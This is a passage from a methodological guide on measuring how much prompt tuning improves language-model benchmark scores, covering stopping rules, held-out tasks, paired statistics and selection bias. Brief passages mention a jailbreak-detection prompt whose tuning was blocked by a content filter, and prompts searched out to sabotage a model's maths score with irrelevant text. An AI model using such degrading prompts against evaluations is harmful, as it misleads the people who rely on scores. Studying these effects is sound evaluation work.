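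The record should also include blocked requests. In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025) tried to tune a prompt for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Microsoft's content filter blocked most of the requests, so they tuned only the solved examples and left the instructions unchanged. Anyone who tunes prompts on dangerous topics can expect similar blocks, and a reader who doesn't know about them may mistake the result for the best the model could do.

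The record should also cover any search for the basic prompt, since a search can widen the gap by lowering the basic prompt's score. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini do worse on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems. Adding a few irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut the score from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

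### Drawing score against effort

An effort curve shows how the score rose with effort. The horizontal axis gives cumulative effort in one unit, such as model calls. The vertical axis gives the validation score of the best prompt found so far, so the curve cannot fall. For the chemistry team, the curve passes through 59% at 240 calls, 69% at 480, 76% at 720 and 80% at 960, then stays level to 1,200. A logarithmic horizontal axis helps when one team used a hundred times as many calls as another.

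A curve of validation scores overstates performance because each point is the best of several results. Agrawal and colleagues therefore mark the final prompt's score on held-out questions with a star beside the curve. A team that wants a full curve of held-out scores can save its best prompt at a few points during tuning and score those prompts after tuning ends. Seeing the scores earlier would influence when the team stopped.

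### When to stop

A fixed budget is the easiest stopping rule to defend. The team decides in advance to stop after, say, 2,000 calls or two working days, so it cannot choose to stop when the score suits it. But the budget may run out while the score is still rising, or long after it has levelled off. GEPA, a prompt optimizer, had 3,593 runs to tune a prompt for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on IFBench, which tests instruction following. It found its best prompt after 678 runs.

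A plateau rule adapts to the task, because the team stops when a set number of revisions in a row, perhaps five, bring no real improvement on the validation tasks. A person tuning by hand can also use the failures to decide, and stop once the most common kinds are fixed and each further fix only leads to new ones. Both rules need a limit on total effort, because a lucky score can keep the search going for a long time.

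When scores stop rising during tuning, the search may simply be stuck. Agrawal and colleagues replaced GEPA's selection rule with one that always revised the best prompt. In one case, the search then found a single improvement and spent the rest of its budget trying to refine it. With the usual rule, the same budget led to a better prompt. A team should therefore try a different kind of revision, or a different optimiser, before reporting that further tuning would not help.

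### Equal effort across models

To compare the elicitation gaps of two models, evaluators must decide what to keep equal. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* kept the procedure equal, giving all six models the same starting instructions, division of tasks and number of trials. An equal procedure is easy to check, and it prevents a team from working hardest on the model it prefers.

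The same procedure can still suit one model better than another. GEPA has an optional step, called Merge, that combines parts of different prompts. With identical settings, it raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by about 1 point and lowered Qwen3 8B's by about 2. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to settings that were wrong for Qwen3 8B. Tuning two models with the same number of calls can also cost different amounts, since a model that reasons at length costs more per call. And if each model writes its own revised prompts, a model that is better at writing prompts gets a better search.

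For a buyer with a fixed budget, the fairest way to compare models is at equal cost. Someone who wants to know how much each model can do should tune each one until its score levels off, and report how much effort each took. Effort curves allow both comparisons, so they are worth publishing even when the headline result uses only one.

### Tuning on the test tasks

The network describes using the same data for tuning and final scoring as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The mistake is often easy to miss. For example, a team might check two finished prompts on the held-out tasks and keep the better one, or read a few held-out failures to find out what went wrong. Either way, the team has now used those tasks for tuning and needs new ones for its final score.

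The same procedure is legitimate when the goal is to solve the specific tasks used for tuning. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to tune a prompt on 35 programming tasks they wanted solved, with the stated aim of overfitting. The share of tasks on which GPT-4o's code ran faster than the standard version rose from nearly zero to over 20%. This result doesn't show how well the tuned prompt would work on other tasks.

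A prompt can also carry answers from the practice tasks. One of GEPA's tuned prompts for HotPotQA includes a sample search for the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. This is harmless unless a held-out question asks about Madeira, in which case the prompt supplies part of the solution. Solved examples pose the same risk when a benchmark contains near-copies of its own questions. Evaluators can search the finished prompt for names, numbers and phrases from the held-out tasks. They can also check whether each instruction would help with new questions, as "Convert all units before calculating" would and "Questions about sodium usually have the answer C" would not.

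### Reusing a prompt on another model

The gains from tuning a prompt often carry over to other models, but only in part. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score over six benchmarks by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The difference varied widely by benchmark. On AIME-2025, the Qwen3 prompt gained 3.3 points, compared with 10.0 for the model's own, but on HoVer, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, the Qwen3 prompt scored 3 points higher. Lemos and colleagues tuned a prompt that directs requests to the right program. Tuning raised its accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the tuned prompt brought no improvement on a cheaper model.

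A change that improves accuracy in one deployment can reduce it in another. Grynets and colleagues tested one change to how a system classified users' requests on three deployments. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on the first, fell by 3.4 on the second and stayed the same on the third. They therefore treat a tuned prompt as specific to the deployment it was tuned on, and store the two together.

If a developer tunes a prompt on its own model and then reuses it on its rivals' models, the rivals will usually show smaller elicitation gaps and lower scores than they would with prompts tuned for them, which biases the comparison in the developer's favor.

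### Metrics that reward the wrong behaviour

A prompt optimiser raises whatever score it is given, so a poor scoring rule leads to a poor prompt. Lemos and colleagues tuned a prompt that had GPT-4o-mini detect faulty code. The untuned prompt had perfect recall, meaning that the model caught all the faulty code, but it classified only 64% of the samples correctly. Tuning for recall raised that figure to 70%, while tuning for correct verdicts raised it to 82%. Recall was a bad target because a model can get 100% by calling all code faulty.

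Grynets and colleagues guard against this with a null-agent check. Before running an optimiser on a metric, they score a dummy system that does no useful work. If the dummy scores well, the metric is rewarding something other than the task. They also found that a judge model reversed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it marked them a second time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. With a judge this inconsistent, a revision can appear several points better only because the marking varied.

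A system's own report of success is an even weaker guide. When Grynets and colleagues checked 216 pieces of converted database code against a real Oracle database, they could show that only 108 were correct. An optimiser that counted clean installations as successes could have kept raising its score while half the code remained unproven.

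## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

A team estimates the elicitation gap by subtracting the basic prompt's score from the tuned prompt's score on the same held-out tasks. Another set of equally suitable tasks would give a somewhat different estimate. The estimate also tends to be too high if the team used those same scores to choose the tuned prompt.

### Six models on seven benchmarks

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* is a good case to work through because it gives scores for every combination of six models, seven benchmarks and five prompting methods. The Stanford researchers compared HELM's standard prompt with four prompting methods from DSPy. The models are now old, so the gaps may be a different size for current ones. The version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the newest model, Qwen3 4B, dates from August 2025.

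HELM's standard prompt averaged 60.5% across all models and benchmarks. A plain prompt with the same instruction in DSPy's layout averaged 61.4%, and adding a request for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 66.2%. The two optimisers, random search and MIPROv2, averaged 66.3%. Nearly all of the gain over the plain prompt therefore came from asking for reasoning, and searching for better instructions and examples added almost nothing. This search added more on IFEval, a test of instruction following, where Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with the plain prompt, 75.3% with reasoning and 78.8% with MIPROv2.

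| Model | HELM's prompt | Best of the other four | Gap | Gap with MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.9% | 4.9 points | 4.3 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.8% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.2% | 7.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 60.4% | 12.6 points | 12.6 points |

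The reported headline gain of 6 points compares HELM's prompt with whichever method did best for each model. With MIPROv2 for every model, the average gain is 5.6 points. For o3 Mini, the best method was the plain prompt in DSPy's layout, so its 2.3-point gain involved no tuning.

The choice between the two plain prompts matters even more on individual benchmarks. On GPQA, Llama 3.3 70B scored 40.4% with HELM's prompt, 55.8% with the same instruction in DSPy's layout, and 56.3% with its best prompt. The model's elicitation gap is therefore 15.9 points when measured from HELM's prompt and 0.5 points when measured from DSPy's.

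When each model had its best prompt, the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, GPT-4o at first trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash, 81.1% to 84.0%, but led 90.7% to 84.2% when both had their best prompts. A lead that large on 1,000 questions is very unlikely to be due to chance. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests calculations from patient notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3 Mini, 35.3% to 34.7%. That difference is too small to show which model is better, but it does show that o3 Mini lost its original 13-point lead.

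### An interval for the gap

Suppose a team scores both prompts on 1,000 held-out tasks. The basic prompt gets 65.0% and the tuned prompt 70.0% (these numbers are invented). The team then counts the tasks on which both prompts led to the same result.

| | Tuned prompt right | Tuned prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic prompt right** | 610 | 40 |
| **Basic prompt wrong** | 90 | 260 |

Let b be the 90 tasks that the model solved only with the tuned prompt, c the 40 it solved only with the basic prompt, and n the number of tasks. The gap and its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between sets of tasks, are

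G = (b − c) / n = 5.0 points

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 1.13 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimated gap, from about 2.8 to 7.2 points. If the team repeated the comparison many times with new tasks, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true gap.

Someone who knows only the two scores might treat the runs as unrelated. The standard error would then be

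√(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) = 2.09 points

and the interval would run from about 0.9 to 9.1 points, nearly twice as wide. This calculation allows for the chance that one prompt got an easier set of tasks, which cannot happen when both prompts face the same ones.

The paired calculation needs the result for each task, which few reports publish. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the correlation r between the two sets of results as well, because a reader can then use

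SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 r SE₁ SE₂)

In the example, the two scores have standard errors of 1.51 and 1.45 points and a correlation of 0.71, which again gives 1.13 points.

Errors on separate benchmarks partly cancel out, so the margin of error for an average over several benchmarks should be smaller than the average of their individual margins. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with HELM's prompt, the Stanford researchers report an average of 64.8%, plus or minus 3.3 points. That margin matches the plain average of the model's margins on the seven benchmarks. Adding the squares of the seven margins, taking the square root and dividing by seven gives a margin of only about 1.3 points. Readers who rely on the published margins would therefore dismiss some real gaps.

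### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether chance alone could explain a gap. It uses only the tasks on which the two prompts led to different results. If the prompts were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 50² / 130 = 19.2

By chance, the value would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 19.2 less than once in 50,000 tries. When there are few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. If 9 out of 100 tasks favour the tuned prompt and 4 favour the basic one, the gap is still 5 points, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 27% of the time.

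*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the test to check whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it less accurate. The researchers point out that tasks on which both versions always succeed or always fail add cost without helping to detect a difference. A team that only wants to know whether tuning helped can leave such tasks out, but it needs them to report the size of the gap. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they look only for losses. Tuning can raise or lower a score, so a two-sided test is safer.

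The Stanford researchers ran a two-sided test on the results of all models and benchmarks together. The step-by-step prompt and both optimisers each did significantly better than HELM's prompt. This shows that the methods helped on average, though not necessarily for every model or benchmark.

### Repeated answers and related questions

A model can answer the same question differently each time, which adds noise to both scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used results from many pairs of models to separate this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, the noise from varying answers was usually larger, so averaging several answers to each question greatly reduces the total noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing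 lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Collecting more answers per question reduces the variance of a score by less and less. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third compared with one, and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because this changes the behaviour under test. Lowering the temperature may not remove the noise either, since Kübler and colleagues note that rounding errors can change a model's answers even at temperature zero.

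Groups of related questions make the simple formulas too optimistic. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For an elicitation gap, the evaluator takes d(i), the tuned result minus the basic result on task i, and calculates

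SE = √( Σ over groups of [ Σ within the group of (d(i) − G) ]² ) / n

All these formulas treat the tasks as a sample from a larger population of similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on that population "generalized accuracy" and performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy". Intervals for benchmark accuracy are narrower because they account only for variation in the model's answers. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes this work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone who plans to use a tuned prompt on new tasks needs the interval for generalized accuracy.

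### How many tasks to hold out

A team can work out in advance how many held-out tasks it needs. For an 80% chance of finding a gap of size G significant at the usual 5% level, the number is

N = (2.80 / G)² × (D − G²)

where D is the share of tasks on which the two prompts lead to different results. In the example, D is 13%, so a gap of 5 points requires about 400 tasks and a gap of 2 points about 2,500. With 200 held-out tasks and the same rate of disagreement, the chemistry team could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more.

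*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied this standard to the ten leading models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. Even with 12,032 questions, the test was too small to reliably separate four of the nine pairs of adjacent models. The number rose to six after allowing for the grouping of questions by subject.

Many standard sample-size calculators are designed for two separate groups. Users may try to correct for pairing by multiplying the answer by 1 − r, but this can give too few tasks. In Kotawala's example, doing this with G\*Power or R's pwr package gives 515 tasks, when the correct number is 1,028.

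### The bias from picking the best prompt

An interval around the gap does not correct for picking the prompt with the highest score. Suppose an optimiser tries 16 prompts on 100 validation tasks, as random search did on most of the benchmarks in the Stanford work. Suppose also that all 16 are equally good, with a true score of 65%. The standard error of each measured score is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 4.8 points

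Some of the prompts will score above 65% by luck, and the optimiser will pick the highest scorer. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of K scores will be κ(K) standard errors too high on average, where κ is 1.03 for 4 prompts, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. With a standard error of about 4.8 points, the best of the 16 prompts will look about 8.4 points better than it is, so a team that reported its score would report a gap of about 8 points even though tuning had achieved nothing.

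The bias is smaller in practice because all the prompts face the same tasks. An easy batch raises every score, including the basic prompt's, without favouring any one of them. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of r, the bias is

κ(K) × SE × √(1 − r)

With a correlation of 0.7, it falls from 8.4 points to 4.6.

Real differences between the prompts reduce the bias further, since the winner may then owe its place partly to quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement as

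(1 − h²) × σ × κ(K)

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. If half of the variance is real and the noise is the same as in the last example, the best of the 16 prompts will look about 3.3 points too good.

People who tune by hand face the same problem, even if they try only one revision at a time. Suppose a revision makes a prompt 3 points worse and the standard error of the comparison is also 3 points. The revision will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured effect will be 4.6 points too favourable on average.

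Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found that luck could account for the whole gain on one benchmark. They compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments with their starting prompt. The best prompt raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, but picking the best of 36 equally good prompts would have produced an apparent gain of 0.8 points on average. They also measured accuracy on comments mentioning whichever group of people the model handled worst, where the best gain was 1.9 points, compared with 2.7 expected by chance. On a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain in the worst-scoring group was 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected by chance, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

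A team that has kept its results for each task can calculate the chance figure in the same way:

1. Draw a new set of tasks at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and use the same set for every prompt.
2. Calculate each prompt's gain over the basic prompt on these tasks, and subtract the gain it had on the original test. This simulates a world in which no prompt is better than the basic one.
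3. Record the largest of the resulting gains.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the average.

The method uses the same redrawn tasks for every prompt, which preserves the correlation between the prompts' errors, so the team doesn't have to estimate it.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open models on MMLU-Pro's maths and law questions. They chose and scored the best prompt on the same questions, then compared its score with a reference score for all the prompts the tuning had kept. The best prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points higher on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method. For one model on maths, the best prompt seemed to beat the default, 17.4% to 16.9%, but the reference score was 16.6%, below the default's. The reference score weights all the kept prompts almost equally, so part of the difference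 between it and the best prompt's score may arise because the best prompt really is better.

Held-out tasks remove the bias because luck on the validation tasks does not carry over to new ones. In the example of 16 equally good prompts, the winning prompt would average 65% on held-out tasks, and the measured gap would average zero. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the purpose of separating the data here is to keep the choice of prompt from influencing the final score, not to stop the model from learning the answers, since choosing a prompt does not train the model.

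Holding tasks out leaves fewer for tuning, and a small held-out set gives a wide interval. Zhang and colleagues get more from a limited set by splitting it many times. In each split, they use one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to score the result, then they average the scores over all the splits. The average estimates how well the procedure for choosing a prompt performs, which may differ from the score of the prompt a team finally uses.

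Both optimisers in the Stanford work selected prompts using separate validation questions, so their test scores are free of this bias. The column of best results does have the bias, because it uses the highest of four scores on the test itself. The effect on the averages is small because there were only four methods and 5,351 test questions for each model.

### Percentage points, errors and odds

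Percentage points are the easiest unit to understand, but the meaning of a gain depends on the starting score. A model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points from a better prompt. Near 0%, a real improvement may barely change the score because most tasks are still far too hard.

The share of errors removed takes account of the room left for improvement:

(S(e) − S(basic)) / (100% − S(basic))

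The gap can also be measured as the change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. The formula in PromptEval uses this scale, on which equal steps in ability change the score less near 0% and 100%. A step of 1 raises a score from 50% to 73%, from 90% to 96%, or from 2% to 5%. Three results from the Stanford work show how much the choice of unit can matter.

| Model and benchmark | Standard to best prompt | Points | Errors removed | Change in log-odds |
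|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini, GSM8K | 88.6% to 93.6% | 5.0 | 44% | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MMLU-Pro | 76.3% to 80.6% | 4.3 | 18% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 4B, MedCalc-Bench | 4.7% to 22.7% | 18.0 | 19% | 1.78 |

The first two gaps are close in points, but o3 Mini's is more than twice as large by either of the other measures. Qwen3 4B's errors fell by about the same share as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly a quarter.

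The share of errors removed is unreliable when few errors remain. A model that scores 98% on 200 tasks makes four errors, so correcting two removes half. Errors in the answer key can also keep a perfect model below 100%. Log-odds are also unreliable near 0% and 100%. On multiple-choice tests, a model that guesses scores well above 0%. Keller and colleagues fit a statistical model that estimates ability and each question's difficulty together. This uses the data more efficiently than simple averages but depends on more assumptions.

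Reporting the gap in percentage points along with both scores is best for most purposes, because readers can then calculate the other two measures.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The unit in which Davidson and colleagues compared improvements across benchmarks in 2023 is called the compute-equivalent gain. If C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would need for the same score, then

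compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The claim that elicitation improves a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute comes from a survey by Davidson and colleagues. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. But only two of the techniques in their summary were ways of prompting. The others included web browsers, agents and further training, so the figure does not measure the effect of better wording alone.

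Davidson and colleagues found that the gains from prompting varied widely between tasks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a version of GPT-3 with solved examples in its prompt beat one 26 times as large without them. On two other benchmarks, adding examples helped only about as much as doubling the training compute. For Google's PaLM, step-by-step reasoning helped on GSM8K about as much as using nine times the training compute, but the gains were smaller with newer models. Davidson and colleagues also think the PaLM figure is too high, because Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little data for its size.

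Expressing the gap as a multiple of training compute can also make a small improvement look enormous. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score by 10 points. A 5-point elicitation gap is then equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(5/10), or about 3. If the tenfold increase raises the score by only 2 points, the factor is 10^(5/2), or about 316. The factor is larger only because extra training helps less in the second case. Using a similar calculation, Davidson and colleagues got a gain of 1,200,000 for one combination of further training and majority voting on a maths benchmark, and they considered some of these estimates implausible.

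Calculating the gain properly requires scores from models of the same family trained with different amounts of compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, many of which gave only a lower bound. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how fast these gains were growing but concluded that there was too little data.

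## Whether stronger models gain less from prompt tuning

An elicitation gap measured on one model usually doesn't hold for the next, so it has to be measured again, which takes hundreds of held-out tasks and often days of tuning. For example, asking for step-by-step reasoning added 61 points to a 2022 model's score on MultiArith, but it adds almost nothing to many current models. This is good evidence that one kind of prompt now helps less. It doesn't settle whether wording in general, solved examples, or elicitation as a whole matters less. People often treat these three claims as one.

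### Evidence that gaps shrink

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tested three prompts on GSM8K's arithmetic problems with three OpenAI models. One prompt gave the problem alone, and another asked the model to think step by step. The third, called Sculpting, told the model that it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and must not use common sense or outside knowledge. On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 88% with the problem alone, 93% with the step-by-step prompt and 97% with Sculpting. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 96.4% with the step-by-step prompt and 94.0% with Sculpting. Khan calls this reversal the "prompting inversion".

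The rules helped the older model, GPT-4o, on a problem in which a host buys 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and got the wrong total. With Sculpting, it used the numbers as given. Khan argues that the same rules made GPT-5 read problems too literally.

The evidence that Sculpting hurt GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that it helped GPT-4o. GPT-4o's 4-point gain comes from four problems that it solved only with Sculpting, and a split of four to none would happen by chance 12.5% of the time. GPT-5 lost 31 problems, which chance is unlikely to explain. However, Khan ran each prompt only once per problem. Khan also lists GPT-5 as a preview dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released a model of that name, so it is unclear which model Khan tested.

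*GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sensitivity to prompting fell as average quality rose across eleven models. The models were given 800 instructions to write out networks of nodes and links, such as "a tree with 10 nodes". Each model received the instructions in four ways: plainly, with solved examples, with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and with both. The study measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of a model's four quality scores, which ranged from 0 to 1. Sensitivity fell by about 0.007 for every 0.1 rise in a model's average quality, but the 95% interval for the slope just includes zero (−0.073, interval −0.135 to +0.002).

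The fall was also uneven. The standard deviation was 0.022 to 0.027 for the three weakest models, 0.007 to 0.008 for two in the middle, and 0.015 to 0.018 for the three strongest. Model family mattered too. Examples with reasoning raised the scores of all three Qwen3.5 models by 0.04 to 0.05 but lowered those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini by about 0.04. Wei and colleagues left out models trained specifically to reason, so their trend line does not cover the kind of model that now leads most benchmarks.

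*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) also found that the trend depends on the model family. It compared older and newer models from three families on 218 programming tasks. Elaborate prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo and sometimes made its results worse, while Qwen2.5 still gained substantially from examples. The Stanford comparison of six models fits the general trend, with gaps from 12.6 points for the weakest model to 2.3 for the strongest.

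### Built-in reasoning

Many newer models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering, even without instructions to do so. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without this mode. The basic prompt asked for only the answer letter.

On eight models that ran without a reasoning mode, five prompts that asked for reasoning each added 3.9 to 4.7 points, with no significant difference between the five. On four models that reasoned by default, none of these prompts changed the average score by more than about half a point. Only one technique had a clear effect on those four models. Having the model write its own background document first lowered the score by 3 points.

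Turning on reasoning mode made more difference than most of the prompts. It raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.7 points, from 61.2% to 73.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4's by just 2.1 points. Raising the reasoning limit eightfold added only another 0.5 to 2.1 points, depending on the model, probably because the models rarely came near the limit.

These results are strong evidence that reasoning prompts add little to a model that already reasons, but weaker evidence about prompt tuning, since Preet and colleagues used published templates and did not adapt them to each model. The two groups also contained different models, so they differed in more than reasoning. Scores also depended on marking. One technique has the model write and solve its own practice questions, so a reply can contain several answers, and marking the first instead of the last would have changed that technique's score by more than 30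 points.

### Why earlier studies disagree

In 2022, the researchers who introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, reported that it helped large models and hurt small ones. In 2025, Meincke and colleagues reported that it mainly helped models that do not reason unless asked, which are often older or smaller. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such conflicts. In 16 of 20 published comparisons, the model was also free to reason with the baseline prompt. If it did, the baseline score already included part of the benefit.

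To measure this, the researchers gave 29 open models three versions of each question:

- The chain-of-thought version asked the model to reason step by step.
- The requested version asked for the final answer alone, without any working.
- The forced version began the model's answer for it and cut the reply off after 16 tokens, or a few words.

They used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, and the logic and language tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 prompt templates per benchmark. They held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, to test their findings.

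Many models reasoned even when told not to. On average, 43% of the requested answers on each maths benchmark were longer than 16 tokens, as were 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. About two thirds of the long maths answers contained a real reasoning step, compared with at most 1% of the short ones.

The effect was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, chain-of-thought added 2.7 points to its requested score and 16.0 points to its forced score. Let w be the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones like forced answers, then

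gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max, w was 79%, which gives 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that the researchers measured.

The choice of baseline also changes the apparent trend with model strength. For each benchmark, Ariel and colleagues calculated how many points the chain-of-thought gain rose for each extra point of baseline accuracy.

| Benchmark | Slope with requested answers | Slope with forced answers |
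|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.32 | +0.34 |
| MATH-500 | +0.03 | +1.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | +0.33 | +0.82 |

On GSM8K, whether stronger models gained less or more from chain-of-thought therefore depended on the baseline. Switching the baseline also reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models. Switching between two templates with the same baseline reversed far fewer pairs.

The forced-answer baseline measures how much written reasoning helps the model, and the requested-answer baseline measures what a chain-of-thought prompt adds for someone who would otherwise ask for a bare answer. A basic prompt, as defined for the elicitation gap, doesn't forbid the model from showing its work. When Ariel and colleagues gave no instruction about showing work, practically all the GSM8K replies were long. Asking such a model to reason adds little to its basic-prompt score, even though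 reasoning helps it a great deal.

Forcing a model to answer directly also has problems. One Qwen model scored 36% on MATH-500 when asked for a direct answer and 51% when the researchers began its reply, although it rarely wrote out any working in either case. On HotpotQA, where chain-of-thought added little, the formula didn't help predict which models gained most. Three leading developers also no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models, so evaluators can get a direct answer only by asking for one or by starting the reply.

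### Tests on current models

On some familiar tasks, the newest models already score so high that a better prompt can add little. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models choose the right dictionary sense of a word in context. The best scored about 95%, so even a perfect prompt could add only about 5 points. In an earlier study of the same kind of task, Meconi and colleagues (2025) found that scores varied by about 5 points between prompt templates.

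In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tried four kinds of prompt optimiser, including GEPA, on GPT-6 and on Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller reasoning model. With one exception, no optimiser brought a significant gain. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, GEPA accepted no new prompts in 28 rounds of revision. One search method, however, repeatedly produced prompts that cut Qwen3.8-Flash's score on a financial analysis task from 0.67 to about 0.13.

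Yang and Li explain these results by arguing that a prompt can correct a model's misunderstanding about the form of an answer, but can't supply facts the model never learned or prevent the output limit from cutting a reply short. When they limited replies to 150 tokens, every method scored close to the minimum. Their explanation is useful for judging in advance whether tuning is worth trying. But the experiments are limited evidence that tuning no longer works, because many had only 20 held-out tasks and a very small search budget. A gain of several points could easily have gone unnoticed.

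The exception was GEPA on the financial task with GPT-6. Yang and Li report a gain of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two scores they print, 0.704 and 0.891, differ by 0.19. They estimate that about a quarter of the 0.14 came from GEPA inferring the scoring rules from its feedback, and the rest from better instructions for the task.

### Where wording still matters

A stronger model can't infer a requirement that the prompt leaves out. GPT-6's gain on the financial task came partly from stating such requirements, including rules for writing the summary. Another example comes from Turing tests by Jones and Bergen, in which people chatted with a human and with GPT-4.5 and had to say which was which. According to *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026), replacing a 21-word prompt with a 187-word one that described a personality and a writing style changed the results by 33 points in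 one group of participants and 42 in another. The short prompt instructed the model to pass as human but didn't describe what sort of person to be.

Unusual formats also leave room for tuning. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) tested eight models on chess positions written as strings of letters and numbers, with a list of the legal moves. Muse Spark 1.2 still gave an illegal or unreadable move 9% of the time, which clearer formatting instructions might fix. The researchers tried six optimisers, which raised some scores, lowered others and left some unchanged, depending on the model and method. Most of these models were cheap, so the results may not hold for flagship models.

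Long instructions with many requirements are another risk. In *GraphInstruct*, adding solved examples lowered quality by 0.034 on tasks that combined at least four constraints, apparently because models copied features of the examples that didn't fit the new task. Examples raised quality by 0.069 on tasks that required a realistic social or molecular network, so a single average over both kinds of task would hide most of both effects.

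Less common languages may be another exception. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), Qwen3-8B chose an answer endorsed in the prompt 71% of the time with one wording in Twi, a language of Ghana, and 4% of the time with another. The test measured deference to the user on a small model with only 48 prompts, so it provides little evidence about accuracy in stronger models.

Even text the evaluator didn't write can affect a score. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that, with reasoning off, GPT-5.1's accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4% over one week, apparently because the provider adds the current date to every prompt.

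### Examples and other kinds of elicitation

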